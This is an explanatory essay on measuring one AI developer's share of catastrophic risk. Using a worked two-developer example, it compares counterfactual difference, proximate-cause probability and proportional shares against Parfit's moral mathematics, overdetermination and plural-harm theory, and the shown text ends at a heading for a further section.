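# How to Measure One AI Developer's Own Share of Catastrophic Risk

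## Three ways to count one developer's risk

A small number of companies train the most capable AI systems, and several people who lead or study the field think these systems could cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes two estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given 20%. Both are estimates of total risk, the probability that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe, so they don't show how much of the risk belongs to any one company.

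There are three main ways to measure one developer's share of the risk. The first is how much the company's presence changes total risk. The second is the chance that the company's own system does the harm. The third treats the risk as a joint product of all developers and assigns the company a proportional share. The three measures give the same number when there is only one developer, but with two or more they can differ widely, and a company can even add risk by one measure while reducing it by another.

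The choice of method matters because many people accept a moral rule against exposing others to a chance of serious harm without their consent (risk imposition). *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who proposes to jump a lifting bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse, and the driver, unlike the head of the AI company, asks them first. The taxi has only one driver, so the whole 1% risk is that driver's. When several developers endanger the same people, we can't apply the rule to any one of them without first deciding which risk is that developer's own.

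### Rules about one's own conduct

In philosophy, a "constraint" is a moral rule against a kind of act, even when the act would lead to better results overall. Rawling's *Deontology* gives the example of a bystander who could calm an angry mob and save many people by killing one innocent person. A consequentialist, who holds that people should always bring about the best results, may recommend the killing. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing the innocent will refuse.

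Rawling shows that the two sides would still disagree even if they agreed about how bad killing is. Suppose a consequentialist accepts that killing an innocent person to quell a riot is terrible in itself, but one such killing is the only way to stop many other people from doing the same. "Minimise killings" then requires the killing, which "do not kill" still forbids. "Do not kill" is an agent-relative rule: it forbids each person to kill, without requiring anyone to reduce the total number of killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) draws the same distinction between norms that each agent must obey and norms whose observance each agent must maximise.

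The same contrast applies to AI. A company that follows the rule "minimise the risk of an AI catastrophe" compares the total risk if it builds AI with the total risk if it doesn't, so it never has to separate its own share of the risk from other people's. It does have to separate them if it follows the rule "do not impose a risk of catastrophe".

Some philosophers reject constraints, or reject this account of them. Rawling mentions the charge that refusing to kill one person, even to prevent more killings, shows only a self-serving wish for clean hands. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* argues against what it calls the usual assumption that constraints are agent-relative. Among philosophers who accept constraints, some hold that they are absolute and others that they give way past a threshold, such as when thousands of lives depend on the forbidden act. An AI catastrophe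 would pass almost any such threshold. A developer could therefore admit that it imposes a risk but argue that its presence averts a greater one. Judging that argument would require knowing the change in total risk as well as the developer's own part.

Philosophers also disagree about what a constraint covers. In one version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it covers only what an agent intends, and an agent who merely risks a death may justify the risk by its good consequences. That version would leave most AI risk outside the constraint, since a developer can endanger people without aiming to harm them. In another version, the constraint covers what an agent causes, but its defenders commonly exclude harms that the agent only hastens or only enables someone else to do.

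Those who do extend the constraint to risk word it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk considers a right that other people not do anything that increases the probability of a harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses a causal wording. When A makes toast, there is a tiny chance that the toaster starts a fire that kills the neighbour, B. B could die in a fire anyway, but on Smith's definition, the risk A imposes is the risk that B dies as a result of A's making toast.

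In the toaster example, the two wordings give nearly the same number because using a toaster doesn't affect other causes of fire. Suppose instead that A replaces a faulty gas stove with the toaster. B's chance of dying in a fire falls, so A has imposed no risk under the probability wording, but still imposes the risk of a toaster fire under the causal wording. A developer that enters a field of more dangerous rivals is in much the same position, since it may lower the total risk while still imposing a risk of its own.

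Both wordings need exemptions, or they would forbid everyday acts that carry tiny risks, such as making toast. One remedy is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Smith objects with a version of Russian roulette in which a player picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping person. The chance of death is one in 600,000, yet the act still seems to be a clear violation of the victim's rights. If Smith is right, a low probability does not by itself show that a risk is permissible, however one calculates it.

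### Two developers and three formulas

We can define the three measures exactly using an invented example with two companies, Developer A and Developer B, of which A is the more careful. Let v(S) be the total risk when only the developers in the set S are active. If A works alone, its system causes a catastrophe with probability 8%, so v(A) = 8%. If B works alone, v(B) = 20%. If neither is active, there is no risk.

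When both are active they race, and only the system that comes first can do the harm. Each developer is first half the time. Haste makes both less safe: A's system fails in 10% of the cases where it is first, and B's in 24%. Total risk is then

v(A,B) = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 24%) = 5% + 12% = 17%.

The higher failure rates under competition are an assumption with some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race in which unsafe moves brought higher rewards and faster progress, but also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led players to make unsafe moves. Such a game only loosely resembles a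 company's decisions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can alter the outcome.

The counterfactual difference is total risk with the developer present minus total risk had it stayed out:

difference for A = v(A,B) − v(B) = 17% − 20% = −3 percentage points.

The proximate-cause probability is the chance that the developer's own system directly brings about the catastrophe:

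proximate-cause probability for A = (chance that A is first) × (chance that A's system fails when first) = 0.5 × 10% = 5%.

Lawyers also speak of proximate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says the term has no precise legal definition and instead covers a cluster of requirements, such as directness and foreseeability. The measure uses only the idea of directness.

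The proportional share multiplies total risk by a weight, w, and the weights of all developers add up to one:

share for A = w(A) × v(A,B) = 0.5 × 17% = 8.5%.

The weight of one half comes from dividing the risk equally. Dividing it by market share or spending on computing would give other weights. A more elaborate method, the Shapley value, divides a joint result by averaging the effect of adding each party over every order in which the parties could join.

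| Measure, in percentage points | Developer A | Developer B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | −3 | +9 | +6 |
| Proximate-cause probability | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Equal share | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

A makes the world safer according to the counterfactual difference, but carries a substantial risk according to the other two measures. Equal division assigns A as much risk as B, the more dangerous company. All these figures follow arithmetically from the same example.

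### Why the numbers come apart

A's entry has three effects. It introduces a 5% chance that A's own system causes the catastrophe. It keeps B out of first place half the time, which removes half of B's 20%, or 10 points. And it makes B hurry, which raises B's failure rate from 20% to 24% in the half of cases that B still wins and so adds 2 points. The sum is 5 − 10 + 2 = −3. The proximate-cause probability includes only the 5. In general, with two developers,

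difference for A = A's proximate-cause probability + (B's proximate-cause probability with A present − v(B)),

which here is −3 = 5 + (12 − 20). The two measures agree only when A's presence leaves the danger from B exactly where it was.

A's difference therefore depends heavily on B. If haste pushed B's failure rate to 30% instead of 24%, total risk would be 5% + 15% = 20% and A's difference would be zero. If haste pushed it to 35%, A's difference would be +2.5 points. A's proximate-cause probability would stay at 5% in both cases. The difference also depends on v(B), the risk in a world without A, which nobody can observe once A exists. An account of that world is called a baseline, and people can disagree about it even when they agree about everything that has actually happened.

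The −3 is also a net figure. If B's failures when working alone are independent of A's failures and of who comes first, and haste adds failures to B's record without removing any, then over 100 runs of the example A's entry prevents 9 catastrophes that B alone would have caused and adds 6 that B alone would not have caused, 4 from A's system and 2 from B's haste. In one more run, A's system causes a catastrophe, but B's would have caused one anyway.

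A company that wants to minimise catastrophes will accept that exchange. Someone who refuses to kill one person to prevent several killings may reject it for the same reason. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the person the bystander kills to calm the mob does not benefit. If an AI catastrophe would kill everybody, A's entry lowers each living person's chance of dying in one from 20% to 17%. Those people might well agree to A's entry if asked, much as a patient agrees to an operation that carries its own risks. But the developer has not asked them, and how far hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent is disputed.

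The table shows a further oddity. The two differences add up to 6 points, yet taking away both developers would remove all 17. The reason is simple algebra:

[v(A,B) − v(B)] + [v(A,B) − v(A)] = 2 × v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) = 34 − 28 = 6.

The sum equals v(A,B) only if the joint risk is the two separate risks added together, which would be 28% here. Epidemiologists have the same problem with attributable fractions, which they often report. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines an attributable fraction as the risk of a disease minus the risk at a baseline level of exposure, divided by the risk of the disease. This is the counterfactual difference as a fraction of the total. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the example of a population in which one exposure doubles the cancer risk of 20% of people and another triples the risk of a different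 30%. The attributable fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to about 54%, but the fraction for both exposures together is about 44%. For some diseases the sum exceeds 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* therefore proposes weights that always add up to 100%, much as proportional shares do.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

The gap between making a difference and doing the harm is widest when a cause has a backup. Three patterns recur.

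Overdetermination occurs when two or more causes are each sufficient for a harm, so the harm would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary for law students, gives the example of two members of a firing squad who hit a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him.

In causal pre-emption, one cause produces a harm before a second cause that would otherwise have produced it can act. For example, one housemate finishes the milk at breakfast, and the other would otherwise have finished it at lunch.

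Replacement means that if one party refrains from an action, another takes that action in its place. For example, when a taxi driver turns down a fare, the next driver in the rank takes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier systems, has explained his part in the race to superintelligence by saying he believes it would happen without him. In the running example, B replaces A whenever A stays out, and B is more dangerous than A.

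When the backup is as harmful as the original, every party's counterfactual difference is zero, so nobody seems to have ruined the soup. The proximate-cause probability works well for the milk, since only one housemate drank it, but less well for the soup. Both cooks spoiled the soup, and if both count in full, the individual figures add up to more than the total. The running example avoids this problem only because one system comes first.

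Courts have long dealt with such cases. They usually ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act, which is essentially a test of counterfactual difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on causation lists the exceptions in Anglo-American law. When two culpable defendants each do enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. In a case of pre-emption, they hold only the party whose act took effect liable. But under another rule the article lists, a defendant whose act did not raise the probability of the harm is not liable for it. If A's system causes the catastrophe, A's lawyers could cite that rule, since A's entry lowered the probability from 20% to 17%. Their opponents could reply that A's system took effect and B's did not.

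Epidemiology has separate names for the two ideas. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain Greenland and Robins's distinction between "etiologic" and "excess" cases. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped to produce the illness when it occurred. In an excess case, the patient would not have fallen ill during the study without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but an etiologic case with a backup cause is not an excess case. Of the five runs in which A's system does the harm, four are excess cases and one is not. Gatto and Campbell warn that where backups are common, a study that measures only excess cases can make a true cause look harmless. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that brings on asthma earlier than it would otherwise have occurred.

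Unlike Greenland and Robins's number of excess cases, a developer's counterfactual difference can be negative, because it subtracts the catastrophes that the developer prevents. Excess cases are a subset of etiologic cases, so their number is at least zero.

### Four uses of a measure

Much of the disagreement over these numbers arises because people want to use them for different purposes. They might use a measure to guide a choice, assign blame, divide compensation or test a constraint, and one measure need not suit all four.

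If A's directors are deciding whether to enter the field and care only about the danger to the world, they need the counterfactual difference, which takes B's presence as given. A government that could stop both companies should instead compare 17% with zero.

Blame depends on more than any of the three numbers. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person has done wrong even if the chamber is empty and nobody is harmed. How wrong it was depends partly on what the player knew and intended, and the same is true of a developer.

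If a catastrophe leaves someone to pay and someone to be paid, compensation requires shares that add up to the whole loss. Counterfactual differences fail here because, in the example, they would cover only 6 of the 17 points and would entitle A to a payment. Proximate-cause probabilities and proportional shares both add up to the whole. Once the harm has occurred and investigators know whose system caused it, that developer's probability becomes one and the other's becomes zero. If nobody can find out, a proportional share may be the only workable rule.

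A constraint might limit how much risk a developer may impose. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Aaronson meant the figure for AI as a whole, but suppose a regulator applied it to each company. A would pass on the counterfactual difference and fail on the other two measures. With a limit of 6%, A would pass on its proximate-cause probability of 5% and fail on its equal share of 8.5%. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to one AI release at a time. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, 35 releases would bring the chance of extinction to just over one half. A limit for each developer would also fail to cap the total risk if the number of developers can grow.

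According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, epidemiologists use one number, the attributable fraction, both to predict how much disease would disappear if a risk factor were removed and to divide up the causes of a disease. The main known risk factors for breast cancer have an attributable fraction of about 25%, and some have concluded that the other 75% is unexplained. That does not follow, because attributable fractions need not add up to 100%.

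One person can reasonably use more than one measure of the same company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explains a move from a grant-making organisation to the AI developer. Carlsmith feels worse about the current landscape without Anthropic than with it, which is a judgement of difference, though about overall value and not risk alone. Carlsmith also thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Developer A's directors could say much the same of their own company, citing −3 points for the comparison and 5% for the danger from their own system.

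## Parfit's trapped miners and two shooters

Dividing the risk equally puts Developer A's share at 8.5%, while the counterfactual difference puts it at −3 points. *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives reasons to distrust both methods. It describes five mistakes people make when they work out how much good or harm one person does as one of many. The first is to give each person a share of the joint result. The second is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that single act count. The other three are to ignore very small chances, very small effects and effects too small to perceive.

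### A share in saving a hundred lives

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, rising floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Parfit imagines being one of five people who could help. He could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If he goes elsewhere, the fifth person takes his place and the miners still get out.

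On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, each rescuer does an equal part of the good. If Parfit joins the rescuers on the platform and the fifth person stays away, his share is 100 ÷ 4 = 25 lives. If all five join, which is the version Parfit works through, it is 20. Both are more than the ten lives he could save instead, so on this view he should join them. Ten people then die who could have been saved, because the other four would have rescued the hundred without him.

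Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting any loss that a rescuer causes in other people's shares. When the fifth rescuer joins, the other four's shares fall from 25 lives each to 20. This reduces their combined share by 4 × 5 = 20 lives, so his net contribution is 20 − 20 = 0, and he should go and save the ten instead.

The repaired view fails in the Second Rescue Mission. The lift again needs four people, but this time nobody can take Parfit's place, and he could save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the joint rescue is 25 lives and he doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so on the repaired view he should save the fifty. The hundred then die, so fifty more people die than if he had stayed. The remedy is to also count whatever he adds to other people's shares. The other three would have saved nobody without him and now have 25 lives each, so his total becomes 25 + 75 = 100.

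After both repairs, the share view has turned into something else. Since the shares always add up to the total,

own share + change in other people's shares = total with the person − total without the person,

and the right-hand side is the counterfactual difference. All four rescuers in the Second Rescue Mission now have a figure of 100 lives, which makes 400 for a rescue that saved 100. Parfit sees no objection in this, since each of them does save a hundred people with the help of the others. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a homelier case. When a speaker wins a debate by the votes of two judges out of three, the speaker and both of those judges were each necessary for the win.

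We can correct Developer A's equal share of 8.5 points the way Parfit corrects the rescuers' shares. A's entry cuts B's share from 20 points to 8.5, a fall of 11.5. Subtracting that fall from A's share gives −3 points, which is the counterfactual difference.

Parfit concludes that an act benefits people only if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been, and harms them only if it leaves them worse off. He admits that this differs from ordinary speech, in which the person who benefits someone is usually the chief or immediate cause of the benefit. Suppose a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if the rescuer doesn't, but nobody else can save K's arm. A rescuer who saved J would ordinarily take credit for saving a life, but Parfit says the rescuer should save K's arm, since J will survive either way. The proximate-cause probability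 is close to the ordinary usage that Parfit sets aside.

Share reasoning remains common outside academic philosophy. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland discuss John Nolt's estimate that the average American's emissions will be responsible for the deaths or suffering of two future people. Nolt divided the harm from all American emissions by the number of Americans. Barry and Øverland point out that his result could be correct even if the total harm would stay the same whichever single American stopped emitting. Similarly, we can't tell from A's 8.5% what would happen to the world if A closed down.

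These examples count against using shares to decide what to do, but they don't give courts a reason to stop using shares to divide damages after harm has occurred.

### Two shots, each enough to kill

The counterfactual difference has its own problem, as Parfit's Case One shows. X and Y shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, so each makes a difference of zero. By Parfit's definition, neither harmed the victim, and anyone who looks only at the effects of single acts must conclude that neither did wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

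Parfit keeps the definition of harm and adds a principle about groups. An act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The principle needs a rule for who belongs to the group, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore picks out the smallest group of people who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. That group includes X and Y but not Astaire.

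The two acts need not be simultaneous. In Case Two, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it takes effect. The smallest group is again X and Y. In Case Three, X again poisons the victim. Y knows this and saves another person's life in the only way possible, which kills the victim at once as a side effect. Y would have left the victim alone if there had been no poison, so the smallest group is X alone. Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly, even though Y does the killing.

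In the running example, this reasoning gives a developer a way out of the group. Suppose the risk itself is the harm, and A entered only because B was already building dangerous AI. If B had stayed out, A would have too, and nobody would have faced any risk. If only A had stayed out, the risk would have been 20%. The smallest group that could have spared people the risk is therefore B alone. The 5% chance that A's system causes the catastrophe no longer matters, just as it no longer matters in Case Three that Y is the killer. Someone who accepts a constraint against imposing risk will find that hard to accept. The result also depends on what A would have done without B, which outsiders cannot observe and A has reason to describe favourably.

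Parfit acknowledges a gap in his membership rule. In the Third Rescue Mission, four people are enough to raise the lift, and five stand on the platform. None of them individually makes a difference, yet together they save the miners. If any two had stepped off, the lift would not have risen, so the smallest group is a pair, but there are ten such pairs. Parfit fills the gap with a further rule that someone who believes a group is already large enough to produce a benefit has no moral reason to join it. His example is a cart that carries water to wounded men in a desert. Once the cart is full, a latecomer's pint would only make it overflow.

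Parfit states this rule only for benefits. If we applied it to harms as well, someone who knew that a group was already large enough to do the harm would have no moral reason to stay out of it. Two shooters who each knew about the other would then both escape blame, which is the conclusion the set principle was meant to prevent.

### Whether taking part matters

Frank Jackson, a consequentialist critic of Parfit, denied that there was any mistake to correct. In *Which Effects?* (1997), Jackson holds that the morality of an act depends on how the world with the act compares with the world without it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) sets out three objections that Jackson made to Parfit.

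One objection is that Y's act cannot be wrong in Case Two and right in Case Three, since Y does some good in both, sparing the victim a painful death in Case Two and saving somebody else in Case Three. Petersson answers that Y does the victim no net good in Case Two, because the painless death also takes away a few minutes of life. That reply is weak, since Parfit writes that the relief from pain outweighs the lost minutes. Petersson's better answer is that Y kills in Case Three only because X has already administered the poison, whereas in Case Two Y would have killed anyway.

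Jackson also objects that consequentialists care how many people die, not who kills them, so once Y is certain to shoot, they have no reason to mind whether X shoots too. Petersson largely agrees. The objection is strong within consequentialism but has much less force against a constraint, since someone who accepts "do not kill" already thinks it matters who does the killing. A developer that accepts a constraint against imposing risk can grant Jackson's argument about outcomes and still regard its own part in the risk as a reason to stop.

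Jackson's remaining objection concerns timing. If X's bullet takes effect just before Y's, Jackson thinks Parfit must excuse Y, so that guilt would depend on tiny details of what happened inside the victim's body. Petersson replies that Parfit's rule puts both X and Y in the group whichever bullet takes effect first, as Case Two shows, and this reading of Parfit is correct.

By the time Jackson's chapter appeared, Parfit had given up part of the principle. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), an unfinished draft, withdraws the appeal to sets of acts with the words "I now believe that the mistake was mine". It distinguishes what is objectively right, given all the facts, from what is subjectively right, given what the agent has reason to believe. In its example, another flooded mine, the miners are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing either shaft's gate saves ten people if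 they are in that shaft and nobody if they aren't, while closing a third gate saves nine for certain. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the other two would turn out better.

On the revised view, the two shooters together act wrongly in the objective sense, but neither does so individually. Whether each acts wrongly in the ordinary sense depends on what each had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think that the shot would kill someone who would otherwise live. If they agreed on the plan beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. Even without an agreement, any chance that the other would hold back is a reason not to shoot. These arguments fail only when each is certain that the other will shoot, and Parfit then turns to their motives.

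The draft also pictures moral choices as positions on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. The two shooters stand in a flat valley that they can climb out of only together. In other cases, a person stands on a low peak, where any step taken alone leads down, even though the group could reach a higher peak. Developer A is on such a peak because total risk rises if it leaves alone but falls to zero if both developers leave. Developer B is on an ordinary slope because total risk would fall if it left alone.

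The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original principle and argues that the agents' intentions separate wrongful from permissible conduct in these cases. This works well for assassins but is harder to apply to two developers who both hope that nothing goes wrong, unless knowingly running a risk counts as a bad enough intention.

People who side with Jackson have to accept some awkward results. Barry and Øverland describe 51 gardeners who shovel waste into a lake until the rising water drowns Robinson, the only inhabitant of an island. One gardener, Tom, knows that the other 50 would have raised the water far enough without him. Jackson's supporters can hold that Tom has no reason to stop, and can explain our discomfort by pointing out that real people are seldom so sure that their act is superfluous. But suppose a third party could save Robinson by imposing a significant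 burden on each gardener. It seems fair to make Tom bear more of that burden than a stranger who took no part. Jackson's supporters have to deny this, or explain why Tom must bear a burden to prevent a harm that he had no duty to avoid causing. A developer with an equally dangerous rival is in Tom's position when a government proposes to make both of them pay for safety measures.

Ben Eggleston argues in *Does Participation Matter?* (2003) that Parfit's two corrections conflict, because Parfit rejects the share view on the ground that joining a rescue that doesn't need you has no value, then defends the set principle on the ground that taking part can matter even when it changes nothing. Petersson replies that taking part could have some value without counting for as much as 25 lives, or even enough to outweigh ten. That is logically right, but it leaves the weight of participation unknown,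 and neither philosopher proposes a way to measure it.

Petersson also offers an account of membership that does not rely on the value of mere participation. An act belongs to the set because it starts a causal process that would end in the harm if nothing interrupted it. X's and Y's shots both start such a process, but Astaire does not. Petersson calls this a tendency, meaning something that happens on a particular occasion, as when ice begins to give way under a skater even if it holds in the end. The collapse of the Newfoundland cod stock may have been overdetermined in the same way. The crews belonged together without any plan or association because each crew's fishing tended towards the same collapse. On this account, the wrong-making feature belongs to the individual act. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is the chance that its system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

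The set principle has the most trouble with effects nobody can perceive. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand desperately thirsty wounded men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. Parfit argued that each person should still contribute, as a member of a group that together relieves great suffering. *The Paradox of Group Beneficence* (Otsuka 1991) attacks the advice to join the most beneficial group when this conflicts with making the greatest difference oneself. Otsuka argues that this advice implies either that each outcome is less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive. In the second case, one outcome can be less beneficial than a second, and the second less beneficial than a third, without the first being less beneficial than the third.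 Anyone who wants to rank outcomes would have to give up a great deal to accept either result.

Otsuka's paradox does not undermine the verdict on the two shooters, because a death is perceptible. It need not undermine comparisons of small risks either. Parfit notes that one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance. If every component in every nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would soon happen. A developer that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to total risk has added a definite amount, even if nobody could notice it.

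### Harming together

Neil Feit's theory of "plural harm", published in 2015, takes Parfit's talk of harming together literally. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, explain that several events can harm a person although no single one does, just as several pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does. In the simplest version of the theory, a group of events harms someone if that person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and this is not true of any smaller group within it.

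Feit's own version is slightly broader. Suppose three people shoot and any two shots are enough to kill. Under the simplest version, each pair of shooters is harmful but the group of all three is not. Feit includes that group by adding that a collection of harmful groups is itself harmful.

Carlson and colleagues answer with the example of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it without causing heartburn, but together they cure it and give him heartburn. Each pill harms him, because without it he would have had no heartburn. Adding these harms together, as Feit does, implies that the two pills together also harm him. But if benefit works the same way as harm, the two pills together also benefit him, because without them he would still have the headache. The same pair of pills cannot leave him both worse off overall and better off overall.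 Feit's refined version, which assigns degrees of harm, leads to the same contradiction when each pill does equal harm.

Returning to the simplest version of the theory does not help much. Suppose X and Y inject a victim with two substances that are harmless separately and fatal when mixed. The victim would have lived if either X or Y had not injected them, so each counts as a harmful group of one. Under the theory, the pair therefore does not harm the victim together, though few cases fit that phrase better. The theory also includes people who seem not to belong. Suppose X shoots a victim dead, and Y, who would otherwise have killed the victim, then shoots the corpse. Y still counts as part of the group that harms. Carlson and colleagues conclude that comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise cannot fully capture what it means to affect someone badly.

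Petersson (2018) defends the opposite position in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, keeping the idea that harm requires making a difference and giving up plural harm. The paper opens with two reviewers who both reject a manuscript at a journal where one rejection is enough. Each would have rejected it whatever the other did, so if they had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, and the author would have been no better off. Since the pair made no more difference than either reviewer did alone, Petersson concludes that nobody harmed the author, individually or together, though the reviewers might still have acted wrongly and share responsibility.

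Much of this dispute is about which alternative to compare with the real world. Parfit and Feit imagine a world in which neither reviewer rejects the paper, while Petersson imagines the world closest to the real one, in which one of them still does. For AI, the choice again depends on who is deciding. A single company must take its rival's presence as given, but a government with authority over both can bring about a world without either, and so can the companies if they reach an agreement that holds.

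Feit continued to use plural harm in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022), to answer an earlier objection from Carlson and colleagues. They had argued that, if harm is a matter of difference, a harmful act can leave someone better off than an alternative that would count as beneficial. Feit's answer depends on plural harm, so any problem that the painkillers and the two injections raise for plural harm also weakens that answer.

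### Membership without an amount

Parfit's set principle identifies the members of a harmful group but doesn't assign an amount of harm to each. Feit's refined theory does include amounts, but only for the harm done by a group. If two shots together shorten the victim's life by forty years, neither theory provides a way to divide those years between X and Y. Shrader-Frechette (1987) raised this problem in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objecting that Parfit presupposed an easy and practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one.

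In the 1988 draft, Parfit allows shares only where the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect, which is the difference made by one act more or less. Pints of water poured into a cart that never fills up meet this condition, because each pint gives the men one pint, both on average and at the margin. The two shooters do not meet it, because the average effect is half a death each and the marginal effect is zero. Where the two effects differ, Parfit's notes recommend using the marginal effect, which for the shooters is the same zero that caused the original problem.

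Parfit warns against assuming that there is a fixed quantity of blame for people to share. In his view, each of the two murderers deserves more than half the blame that a lone murderer would. Eggleston compares this to the American tort rule on two sufficient causes, under which each defendant is liable for the entire harm. Other theorists have since tried to specify how much blame each person deserves, using formal measures of responsibility.

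### One shared flaw or two separate ones

We can see what is at stake by changing the running example. Suppose the two developers no longer race. Both systems operate side by side, and either is capable of causing the catastrophe by itself. The developers have used such similar methods that there is a 10% chance that both systems contain the same fatal flaw, and otherwise both are safe. Then

v(A) = v(B) = v(A,B) = 10%,

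difference for each = 10% − 10% = 0,

equal share for each = 10% ÷ 2 = 5%.

Each system also has a 10% chance of being a sufficient cause of the catastrophe. In 10 of 100 runs of the example, the two developers are in exactly the same position as X and Y.

Now suppose instead that each system has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw of its own, and that the two flaws are independent. Both systems are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so

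v(A,B) = 100% − 81% = 19%,

difference for each = 19% − 10% = 9 percentage points,

equal share for each = 19% ÷ 2 = 9.5%.

Over 100 runs, A's system alone is flawed in 9, B's alone in 9, both in 1 and neither in 81. A's system is no more dangerous than before, since it still has a 10% chance of being flawed. But A's difference has risen from zero to nine percentage points because A's flaw now usually occurs without B's.

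In a variation based on the two injections, neither system is dangerous alone, but there is a 10% chance that they interact and cause a catastrophe. Then v(A) and v(B) are both zero, v(A,B) is 10%, and each developer's difference is the full 10 percentage points.

| Percentage points | Shared flaw | Independent flaws | Dangerous only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Counterfactual difference, each | 0 | 9 | 10 |
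| Equal share, each | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Chance of being a sufficient cause, each | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The equal share is the same whether the developers share a flaw or their systems are dangerous only together. But one developer's withdrawal would achieve nothing if the flaw is shared, and would remove the whole risk if the systems are dangerous only together. Under the other two measures, a developer that considered only the difference its withdrawal would make would miss the shared flaw, and one that considered only whether its own system could do the harm alone would miss the interaction.

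We use the chance of being a sufficient cause here because the proximate-cause probability depends on timing. If the shared flaw makes both systems fail at the same instant and each counts as a direct cause, each developer has a proximate-cause probability of 10%, and the two figures add up to twice the total risk. If chance decides which system fails first, and only that one counts, each developer's figure is 5%. If A's system always fails first, A's figure is 10% and B's is zero. A constraint based on the proximate-cause probability would then treat B as harmless just because its equally flawed system fails slightly later.

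Between a shared flaw and independent ones lie any number of intermediate cases. Let each system be flawed with probability p, and let q be the probability that both are. Total risk is then 2p − q, and for each developer

difference = p − q,

equal share = p − q/2,

chance of being a sufficient cause = p.

The equal share is always halfway between the other two measures. If the flaws coincide more often, q rises and each developer's difference shrinks, but the chance that its own system is deadly stays the same. For example, if p = 10% and q = 5%, total risk is 15%, the difference is 5 percentage points and the equal share is 7.5%.

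Parfit's set principle is most useful at the extreme where q equals p and the developers share any flaw. The smallest group whose absence would have removed the risk is then both developers, so both belong to it even though each adds zero risk by itself. When the flaws are independent, each developer already adds 9 points by itself, and the principle is needed only for the one run in a hundred in which both systems are flawed.

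The equal share falls as more developers have the same flaw, even if total risk stays the same. With ten such developers, total risk is still 10% and the difference each company makes is still zero, but the equal share is only 1%. All ten would meet a limit of 2% per developer, although each operates a system with a 10% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe alone. Similarly, the fifth rescuer on Parfit's platform cut everyone's share from 25 lives to 20 without saving any more lives.

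The zero also assumes A's directors know that the flaw is shared and that B will stay, and they are unlikely to know either. If they think shared and independent flaws are equally likely, A's expected difference is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 9) = 4.5 points. Even if the flaw is certainly shared, a 20% chance that B withdraws for its own reasons gives A an expected difference of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, because if B withdraws, A's system is the only one left that could cause the catastrophe.

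## George the chemist and the arms seller

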